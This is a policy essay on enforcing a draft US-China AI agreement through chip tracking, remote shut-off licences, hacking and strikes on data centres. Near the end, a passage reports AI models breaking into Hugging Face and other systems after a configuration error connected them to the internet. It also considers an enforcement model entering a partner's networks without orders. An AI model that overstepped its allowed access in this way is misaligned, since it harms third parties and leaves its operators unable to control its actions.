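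Tracking collects information about a chip, while remote shut-off lets someone other than the owner disable it. They are technically close because both need a chip that can prove its identity and recognise messages from an authorised sender. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, planned a bill covering both. It would direct regulators to require tracking and to stop chips without a valid export licence from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. In a talk that May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) also proposed licences that expire and international cooperation on licensing.

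Engineers could build a shut-off function in two ways. A chip could run until it received a command to stop, but its owner could block that command by disconnecting the chip. Alternatively, a chip could run only while it kept receiving new licences, so disconnecting it would make it stop once its last licence expired. Expiring licences are better for dealing with hidden clusters because nobody has to reach the chip to shut it down. This also makes them more dangerous to a partner, because the issuer could shut down the partner's chips by not renewing their licences and blame a technical fault while the partner investigated.

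Longer licences would give the partner more warning. With thirty-day licences and evenly spread expiry dates, half the partner's chips would still be running fifteen days after renewals stopped. This might be enough time to negotiate or threaten retaliation. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the draft agreement's training ceiling in under two and a half days, so a thirty-day licence would often expire too late to stop it. A one-day licence would stop the hidden project, but it would leave the partner only hours to respond if its own renewals stopped.

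### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The bill allows three ways to establish where chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. Inspectors could visit the facilities, companies could attest to the chips' location, or the chips could send location signals. An attestation is reliable only if the company is honest and keeps accurate records. Inspectors can check directly, but they need time and the host country's permission. Location signals are the toughest option and the only one that requires adding a function to the chip.

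The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, so Foster is the only source for the account.

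Nvidia's own products partly support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool against smuggling. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) noted that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was then about to face questions in Congress about export controls.

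The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions that Nvidia has sold. It estimates their location from communication delays and from telemetry, the data that servers report about their own operation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Depending on what it includes, telemetry might also show how busy the chips are, which would be more revealing to a rival than their location. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect. Tracking now seems feasible, though a tool that works with cooperative customers might still fail against a government that feeds it false data.

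At the start of December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Its supporters wanted to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, and the text of the defence package was due within days (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

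### China's reaction to the H20

China had already objected to chip tracking a year earlier, in a dispute over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers with its performance limited to comply with American export controls. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a system.

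According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator's statement gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. A news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) makes the second claim stronger, saying the experts revealed that Nvidia's chips already have these functions. Neither version describes a backdoor found in an H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

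Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might be able to control their products remotely, and suggested using Chinese chips for the most sensitive posts. Geopolitechs connects the regulator's concern to the Chip Security Act and to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that month, which proposed exploring location verification to keep chips out of "countries of concern". A US proposal was thus enough to raise suspicion in China about chips already on sale there.

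The threat to Nvidia was a formal security review, since the summons was not a penalty and the fines for the violations in question were trivial for the company. When the American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products, and other Chinese customers became cautious too. Informal pressure seems to have been enough to deter Nvidia's customers. In August 2025, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator that had summoned Nvidia had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

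It is hard to know how much of this came from fear of tracking. China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years, and a security scare helped Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. American officials had also caused offense in China by describing the H20 as an outdated chip that would help hold Huawei back. If the security concern was partly a pretext, Beijing might accept tracking when it stood to gain from it.

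The dispute is also imperfect evidence about joint enforcement, because the tracking proposal was aimed at China from the start. Chinese officials might judge a system for catching third parties differently if their own engineers had helped design it. But the regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together, though the lawmakers' proposal it cited concerned tracking. American negotiators seeking Chinese consent to location checks would probably have to show that the same mechanism could not disable a chip. They would also have to overcome suspicion of secret methods. According to press reports in August 2025, American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some server shipments that they thought might end up in China.

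### Who can hide a function in a chip

An H100 contains about 80 billion transistors. A buyer can test whether the documented functions work, but has no practical way to prove that the chip does nothing else. The designer is much better placed to know what the chip does, because it designs the circuits and usually writes the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. A manufacturer could also tamper with the design, but it would have to understand the design well and get past the designer's checks.

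If the United States and China required every AI chip to contain a tracking or shut-off function, the United States would have far more opportunity to hide something in China's chips than China would have in American ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and China owns many of them. American data centres contain very few Chinese AI chips, though they do use Chinese electrical equipment.

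China could protect itself from hidden functions in foreign chips by using chips from its own companies, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that its domestic supply chain already produces some notable ones. But American officials would then have to trust a mechanism that Chinese engineers had built, and might suspect the engineers of including a secret way to switch it off. Some engineers hope to solve both problems with chips that each side can audit.

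The draft agreement might also make it harder for China to reduce its dependence on American chips. It restricts research on better AI chips and better ways of making them. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so Washington could block China from buying the best machines, but sales of finished AI chips would normally go ahead. China would get easier access to American chips than it has now, but would give up much of its chance of making equally good ones. A Chinese government worried about hidden functions might consider this a bad deal.

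A 2024 study by Aarne and others, which Scher and colleagues rely on, estimated that ideal on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. These would have to withstand a capable state that might try to break them but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions could be ready in months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that study. They thought engineers might be able to retrofit existing chips within one or two years if someone was already tracking the chips.

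### Shut-off powers in the draft agreement

The draft agreement and its commentary mention several ways of putting a member's chips out of action.

| Method | Who could use it | What the owner could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Powering off the hardware while inspectors watch (Article VII) | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | Refuse, which the inspectors would see |
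| Remote deactivation (Article VII) | The Executive Council, by consensus | Disconnect the chips or tamper with the function beforehand |
| Mutual kill switches (notes to Article XV) | Either sponsor alone | The same, and use its own switch in return |
| Licences that need several parties' approval (notes to Article XV) | Any of those parties, by withholding approval | Keep using the chips until the licences run out |
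| Keeping important AI infrastructure in other countries (notes to Article XV) | The host, or another power that can reach the site | Very little |

Article VII lists remote deactivation among the methods the technical body may use to verify how members use their chips. It would let the Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified", so the Council wouldn't have to prove a violation and could disable the chips of a government that was only protecting military secrets.

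The consensus rule would let the United States and China each veto a Council order to disable its own chips. Other members would have no veto because they would not sit on the Council, so the United States and China could together shut down a Japanese or Indian data centre. The veto would not fully protect the United States and China either, because a chip with a shut-off function will respond to any command that carries the right cryptographic signature, whether or not the Council has voted. If an American company had designed the function, China would need to be sure that the company had kept no copy of the signing key and built no other way in.

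The power-off rule in the same article carries much less risk. If the technical body could not tell what a cluster was doing, it would require the owner to turn the hardware off, and inspectors or another approved method would confirm that it stayed off. This process is slow, and a hostile government could refuse to comply. But it would suit a partner that fears betrayal, because nobody abroad could stop its chips without its knowledge.

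Under Article XV of the draft, a member that withdraws would have to give a year's notice and then destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues therefore mention that American and Chinese officials could agree to install mutual kill switches, which would let either country permanently shut off the other's clusters. They left this out of the draft, which they say sticks to minimal deterrence.

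Each side's switch would be built to be used on the partner, so neither would need to redirect it secretly. The danger would be that one side used it without good cause, for example during a crisis over Taiwan. The threat of retaliation might deter this, as in a more orderly version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If the United States shut off China's clusters, Chinese officials could still shut off America's, because sending the command does not require AI chips. Neither side would gain much by going first, which makes mutual switches less dangerous than weapons that can destroy the other side's ability to retaliate.

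The arrangement would depend on both switches working, and each country would have good reason to disable the ones in its own chips. Inspectors could check for tampering by firing the switches in a random sample of chips. If a country had tampered with one chip in ten, a test of thirty would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of detecting it. Thirty H100s cost roughly $1 million in 2025, so the test would be affordable even though it would destroy them. But the result would hold only for the day of the test. In a crisis the owner could disconnect its clusters from the outside world, and a country with its own chip factories could prepare replacements without switches.

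The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, so it would probably lose more in a mutual shutdown, at least for now. Switches that permanently disable chips would destroy those that run hospital software and logistics along with those that train models. Hackers could also target the switches. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a reasonable one. A third party that stole the keys could disable both partners' clusters, and each partner might blame the other.

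If a chip needs a licence approved by both Washington and Beijing to keep running, either government can stop it alone by withholding approval, even though shared control may sound safer. Only a shut-off that required both governments to agree would protect each partner from the other.

Remote shut-off would increase the partners' exposure more than any other chip-based tool. Today the United States could disable China's data centres only by hacking, sabotaging or bombing them, and each of these takes preparation and may fail. A working shut-off function would let it disable them in seconds, including those that American intelligence had never found.

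### The Entity List

Export controls stop future deliveries but leave existing chips running. The United States has already turned them from one kind of target to another. The US Commerce Department created the Entity List in February 1997 to name foreign organisations that might divert American goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods covered by the rules needs a licence, which the department often refuses. One of the first entries was the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the department added many organisations from both countries.

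In 2008 the department widened the grounds for listing to cover any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, so it could now list a telephone company as well as a weapons laboratory. The department listed ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, in 2016 for breaking sanctions on Iran, and Huawei in May 2019 on similar grounds. That October it added Chinese surveillance and AI companies, including SenseTime and Hikvision, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In 2020 it listed SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

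Huawei designed its own chips and had them made in Taiwan, so at first it could still get many of them. In 2020 the department extended the list's reach by requiring foreign factories to obtain a licence before using American technology to make chips for Huawei. Practically every advanced factory uses American equipment or software, so Huawei lost its Taiwanese supplier. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

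In this way, a tool against weapons proliferators gradually became a means of holding back a rival's technology companies. Officials changed the criteria, then the kind of company they listed, and then the territory the rules covered, and they could point to a security reason each time. An export control system that the United States and China set up against third parties could develop in the same way, especially if its rules allowed members to act against "dangerous" AI in general.

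The comparison is limited because China never helped to run the Entity List, and a Chinese weapons laboratory was on it within months of its creation, so the United States did not betray a partner by using it against China. The change also took more than twenty years and happened in public. Huawei had time to stockpile chips, and temporary licences let some of its American suppliers keep serving existing networks until August 2020. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. A country can adapt to export controls over months or years, but it would not have that time if someone disabled its chips overnight.

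Joint export controls would also give the United States little new power over China. China would be more exposed only if it came to depend on the easier purchases the draft agreement allows and the partnership then broke down.

### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why some governments can use trade and communications networks against others. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, because banks, companies and internet users all want to connect where everybody else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either,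 the government also needs institutions capable of using its authority.

One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under US pressure, the European Union had SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, so a network that governments had first used to watch terrorists became a way to punish a state. In 2022, three years after the article appeared, Western governments had SWIFT disconnect several Russian banks.

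The AI chip industry has hubs of the same kind. Nvidia dominates design, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print their finest features. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that the processors need. The United States uses the Entity List to exploit these chokepoints, sometimes through allies' companies. Location verification would add a panopticon by showing where the chips go after the sale.

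A joint enforcement system would deliberately create another hub. Every new AI chip would be recorded in one register, and all sales to outsiders would need approval. The United States had to pressure SWIFT, a foreign company that other governments also regulated, whereas the draft agreement would give both sponsors the full register automatically. The sponsors would have equal access to this information, but the chokepoints would still be mostly in the United States and allied countries.

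Farrell and Newman predict that states vulnerable to such pressure will look for ways around the hubs. China's turn away from the H20 fits this prediction, although its search for self-sufficiency began long before anyone proposed tracking its chips. If China succeeds, American designers will have fewer chances to hide anything in Chinese data centres, and export controls will hurt it less. Joint enforcers would also lose some of their power over third parties, because countries could avoid American controls by buying from China unless Beijing applied the same restrictions.

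China has chokepoints of its own. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced export controls that covered even some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American rules cover foreign chips made with American tools. It suspended these controls the following month as part of a trade truce. China could therefore retaliate if Washington misused joint controls on chips. Most other members of the agreement would have no comparable defense.

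## Access to computer networks

Tracking and shut-off functions only work on chips that have them. If a third party trains a forbidden model on older chips, or on chips whose owner has disabled the functions, enforcers could try to hack the project. They might copy files to find out how far the training has got, corrupt the training run or interfere with the building's cooling. Hacking is cheaper than an air strike and less likely to kill anyone, so governments would probably try it first. The draft agreement allows both spying and sabotage of this kind.

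### Breaking in before there is a reason to

Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, explain that a damaging cyberattack usually depends on months or years of work inside the target's network. The intruders learn how the network is structured, find its weak points and make sure they can get back in. Since 2010 the Pentagon has called this operational preparation of the environment. An army can develop and test a missile at home, but hackers have to do much of the equivalent work on the enemy's computers. When hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015, investigators were more impressed by their long reconnaissance than by their tools or expertise. Attacks that skip this stage tend to be weak, like those Iranian hackers launched against American banks in 2012.

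Hackers who wanted to stop an AI project would have to learn which machines were training the model and where the developers kept copies of it. If they wrecked a training run but missed the latest copy, the developers might lose only a few hours' work.

Enforcers would also have little time, since a large hidden cluster could reach the training ceiling within days. Buchanan and Cunningham think hackers who start preparing only once a crisis has begun are almost certainly too late. Enforcers would therefore want access to any network where a forbidden project might one day appear. This could include the networks of cloud companies, universities and telephone carriers in countries that had done nothing wrong.

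### The cybersecurity dilemma

A hacker who can read a file can often delete it, and software installed to watch a machine may also be able to stop it. Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), argues that this recreates the security dilemma in computer networks. States break into each other's networks early so that they have weapons ready for a future conflict. They also break in to defend themselves, because they can learn a lot about a rival's hacking tools from its hackers' computers. A state that finds an intruder cannot tell which purpose the intruder has, and tends to fear that it is preparing an attack.

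In one of Buchanan's examples, the US National Security Agency (NSA) traced a group of Chinese hackers to five of the computers they worked from. It found the source code of their new tools and a list of future targets, with biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA used such information to block other intrusions, including one aimed at four of the most senior American military leaders. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what China would have thought if it had discovered the American hackers.

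States also prepare attacks on countries they are negotiating with. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) reports that while the Obama administration was seeking a diplomatic settlement with Iran, American hackers got into Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems in case the talks failed. Kello thinks Buchanan pays too little attention to hackers who work for no government. In 1998 teenagers broke into American military logistics systems during a period of tension with Iraq, and Pentagon officials at first blamed the Iraqis. A third party facing joint enforcement would have good reason to provoke the same kind of mistake between the partners.

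Defenders can sometimes guess an intruder's purpose from the target. A waterworks holds few secrets worth stealing, so someone who hacks it is probably preparing sabotage. AI data centres are harder to judge because a rival would have strong reasons both to steal from them and to stop them. An intruder's purpose can also change without the defender noticing. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the 2015 blackout in Ukraine began as a spying operation. An intruder's government could promise not to do damage, but the promise would not be very convincing, and making it would mean admitting to the intrusion, which would help the defender end it.

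Hacking is an awkward form of verification. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, which in practice mostly meant leaving satellites alone. If a similar promise covered hacking, China would have to leave American hackers in its data centres and assume they were only checking compliance.

However, surveys, simulations and studies of past cyberattacks suggest that states seldom retaliate against intrusions with force, perhaps because most attacks do too little damage. A government may even take hacking as a sign that its rival wants to avoid open war. Buchanan and Cunningham accept these findings but doubt how far they apply to a military crisis between great powers. When they wrote, the United States and China had not faced such a crisis since both acquired offensive hacking abilities in the mid-2000s.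 They conclude that the risk of unintended escalation cannot be dismissed.

### Turning access against the partner

Hacking is the joint enforcement tool that is easiest to redirect at a partner without visible change. If American hackers switched from a third party's network to a Chinese one, China would have no warning and might not detect the intrusion.

Software flaws are especially easy to reuse. A flaw in a common operating system or in Nvidia's software could let enforcers into the partner's cluster as well as a third party's.

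Enforcers might have to go through the partner's systems to reach a third party. For example, a developer in Southeast Asia could rent servers from a Chinese cloud company whose administrators also look after data centres in China. Huawei equipment carries telephone and internet traffic in many countries. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had infiltrated Huawei's networks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025). The New York Times reported in 2014 that the NSA had wanted to look for links between Huawei and the Chinese army and to learn how to exploit the company's equipment in other countries. Infiltrating Huawei could thus have given the United States access to third parties. An enforcement operation against a third party could also give it access to a Chinese company's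 systems.

Hackers cannot reuse everything, because an attack has to fit its target. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that the code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges could not have damaged North Korea's. American hackers would still have to get into each important Chinese data centre and learn how it worked. But AI data centres probably have more in common with each other than uranium plants do, and the network records that inspectors collected would save the hackers some reconnaissance.

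Each country's hackers may already have a good deal of access to the other's networks. Each government accuses the other of breaking into systems that its own economy depends on.

### Volt Typhoon and the National Time Service Center

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they said worked for the Chinese state. They reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam, where the United States has major military bases. In some cases it had kept its access for at least five years. Once inside, it did little except study the networks and collect passwords, which it periodically updated. The agencies concluded with high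 confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

China denies this. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims* reports that ThreatMon, a security company whose research the centre had cited, said the centre had misrepresented its work.

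In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the campaign at a meeting in Geneva the previous December and had linked it to American support for Taiwan. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the article's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as an admission. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the story "complete disinformation" and accused the United States of cyberattacks on China's critical infrastructure.

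China's Ministry of State Security made its own accusation on 19 October 2025, saying that the NSA had been hacking the National Time Service Center since 2022. The centre provides the standard time that Chinese banks, power companies, telephone networks and armed forces rely on. The hackers had allegedly got into staff members' phones and then the centre's computers, using 42 specialised tools. The ministry also said they had tried to get into a ground-based timing system to sabotage it, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*. Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, lists power cuts, financial disruption and failed space launches among the possible results.

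The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation. The US embassy in Beijing did not address it and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. Fortune (2025) noted that the ministry's post contained no evidence, although China's computer emergency response team published a technical analysis. The Record reported that no allied government or private company had supported the Chinese claim.

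The public evidence is stronger for Volt Typhoon, because American agencies examined the victims' networks, several allied governments endorsed the findings and private researchers saw the same behaviour. The Chinese accusation is still plausible given what the Snowden documents revealed about the NSA. If both accusations are true, each country has already tried to position itself to disrupt the other's essential services, and joint enforcement would add less to the threat than it first appears.

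Joint enforcement could still provide an excuse for hacking a partner's networks. If China found American hackers in a Chinese cloud company today, it would treat them as spies or saboteurs. Under joint enforcement, Washington could reply that the hackers were targeting a third party's project on the company's servers, and Beijing might be unable to disprove it.

### Salt Typhoon and access built for the police

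Outsiders can also exploit access that a government has created for its own use. American telephone companies must maintain systems that let the authorities monitor a suspect's calls with a court order. In 2024 investigators concluded that Salt Typhoon, another group they linked to the Chinese state, had reached some of these systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026). CISA and the FBI confirmed that hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests. Salt Typhoon also targeted the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during that year's presidential campaign.

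China rejects this accusation too. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited American press reports that the hackers had exploited a "backdoor" that US intelligence had created to spy on American citizens. The ministry had a point about the weakness, whoever the hackers were, because American law had required the companies to build it.

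In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a break-in to one of its surveillance systems. The break-in exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find out which of its agents had been discovered. Press reports suggested that China was responsible, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this.

A shared list of the networks that enforcers had entered would be a similar target. A third party that stole the list could shut the enforcers out or feed them false information. Another state, such as Russia, could take over the access for its own purposes. Each partner would also depend on the other's security, and would have trouble telling whether a leaked list had been stolen from the other partner or deliberately passed on by it.

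### Why sharing a flaw is so costly

Hackers especially value flaws unknown to the software's maker, because the maker cannot repair them. Suppose the NSA knows of one in a program used by a hidden AI project, and shares it with Chinese intelligence so that they can act together. China can then fix the flaw in its own systems, so the NSA can no longer use it there. Chinese hackers can also use it against any American hospital or power company that runs the program. The NSA could protect these organisations by telling the maker, but the maker would then send the repair to all its customers, possibly including the hidden project.

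A government that shares a satellite photograph reveals something about its satellite but can go on using it. Hacking methods are harder to keep using once revealed. Buchanan quotes Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator under Barack Obama, as saying that they are "very easy to defend against" once the other side knows much about them.

Using a flaw without sharing it still carries some of the same risk. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group that other researchers link to Chinese intelligence had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the tools leaked publicly. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an American attack. A partner that knew the time and place of an operation in advance would have a better chance of observing it and copying the tools.

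Both governments would also have reason to leave dangerous flaws unrepaired. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar tension in schemes where rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage: security at AI projects would have to be good enough to stop models from spreading to non-state groups, but poor enough for rival governments to get in.

### Stuxnet

The best-known joint cyberattack on a third state is Stuxnet, which researchers and journalists widely attribute to the United States and Israel. Neither government has acknowledged it. The code took over the equipment controlling centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant, changed their speed and showed operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges in 2009 and 2010.

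The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and earlier spying software had gathered information from Iranian targets. According to the New York Times in 2012, they tested the code on centrifuges of the same type. They also needed a way to get the code into Natanz, which was not connected to the internet. The two countries pooled intelligence, equipment and hacking skills as close allies. If the United States and China did the same, each would learn how some of the other's best hackers worked. A practice attack on a data centre full of Nvidia chips would also prepare each to attack the other's data centres.

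Stuxnet then spread far beyond Natanz. A security company in Belarus found it in 2010, and by September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. It did little damage elsewhere because it checked for Natanz's equipment before acting. The New York Times reported that some American officials blamed the escape on a change the Israelis made to the code. Whether or not they were right, each partner in a joint operation may be able to alter the weapon without the other's agreement. An attack on a hidden AI project might be harder to contain, because code that looked for large groups of Nvidia chips would also find them in both partners' own data centres.

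### What AI has changed

AI models can now do some of the work that used to take teams of specialists. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A few days later OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

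Faster hacking could ease some of the problems of joint enforcement. If models could explore a network in hours, enforcers would not need to maintain access to as many networks in advance, so the partner would find fewer intruders. A country would also give up less by sharing a flaw if another model was likely to find it soon anyway. But the partners would need less time to prepare an attack on each other, so each would have less chance of discovering one before it happened.

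On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had promptly told the US government and were keeping their methods secret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that three days earlier the NSA, with the support of eight large technology companies, had urged organisations to move to the new standards faster. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

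American officials therefore knew about these weaknesses before the public did. A partner in joint enforcement might expect to hear about such a discovery early, since its own networks could be at risk. But if Washington gave Beijing the details, Chinese intelligence might be able to read American messages it had already collected. If the weaknesses affect the chips' cryptographic signatures, anyone who knew of them might also be able to forge an order to shut down a data centre remotely. The companies have not said which systems are affected.

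Models have also hacked real companies by mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that month, and both companies temporarily paused training on new models, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic later explained that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

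If American enforcers used an AI model to break into a third party's project, the model might also enter the systems of the Chinese cloud company hosting it. Chinese defenders would see an American intrusion and could not tell whether anyone had ordered it. The American operators might not know at first what the model had done. They could support a claim that the intrusion was accidental by handing over the model's instructions and records, but these might show China which security flaws the United States knew about. If they withheld the records, China would have little reason to believe them, especially since a government could make the same claim about a deliberate intrusion.

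The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September might help if the Americans called before the Chinese discovered the intrusion. Before that month's talks, the Center for American Progress urged the US delegation to brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face incident and take their questions. Such a briefing would be much harder after a secret government operation, because the answers might expose other operations still under way. Requiring human approval before a model entered any network would make accidents less likely, but it would slow the enforcers against a project that might need only a few days.

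## Forces that can strike data centres

If hackers cannot stop a forbidden AI project, perhaps because its developers have cut it off from outside networks, enforcers could bomb the data centre. The draft agreement allows this as a last resort. A few cheap drones might be enough to disable an ordinary data centre near a border, but destroying one in a bunker under a mountain takes heavy bombers and very large bombs. The same bombers could attack another country's nuclear command posts.

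### What an attacker needs

An attacker has to find the data centre, reach it, get past its air defences, hit it with a powerful enough weapon, and check whether the attack worked. Most data centres are large, thin-walled buildings with transformers, generators and cooling equipment on the roof or in the yard. Wrecking this equipment would quickly stop the chips. The owner could restart them after repairs, though replacing a large transformer can take more than a year. To destroy the chips, the attacker has to hit the halls that house them.

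A site deep inland may be out of range of missiles fired from the sea, and aircraft have to spend longer in defended airspace to reach it. If the chips are under a mountain, only the heaviest bombs can threaten them, and the attacker needs to know where the tunnels run. A buried data centre still has weak points, because it needs power and must have vents or pipes to carry heat to the surface. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses roughly 150 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat.

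Burying a site also makes damage harder to assess. A satellite photograph of a collapsed roof is fairly good evidence that an attack worked, but a photograph of a crater on a mountainside is not. Neither shows whether the owner had moved the chips out before the attack.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. After one fire, the authorities cut power to a cluster of AWS sites, and the outage affected banks and other financial institutions, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged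 in drone strikes* (Tuoi Tre News).

AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or flood in one should leave the others working. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline. All the zones in a region are within 100 km of each other, so an attacker who can reach one can probably reach the rest.

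Some of the damage lasted. In September AWS said that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Outside estimates usually put Iran's Shahed attack drones at $20,000 to $50,000 each, about the price of an H100 chip. AWS had guards, fences and cameras, but Chan points out that these are meant to keep out intruders.

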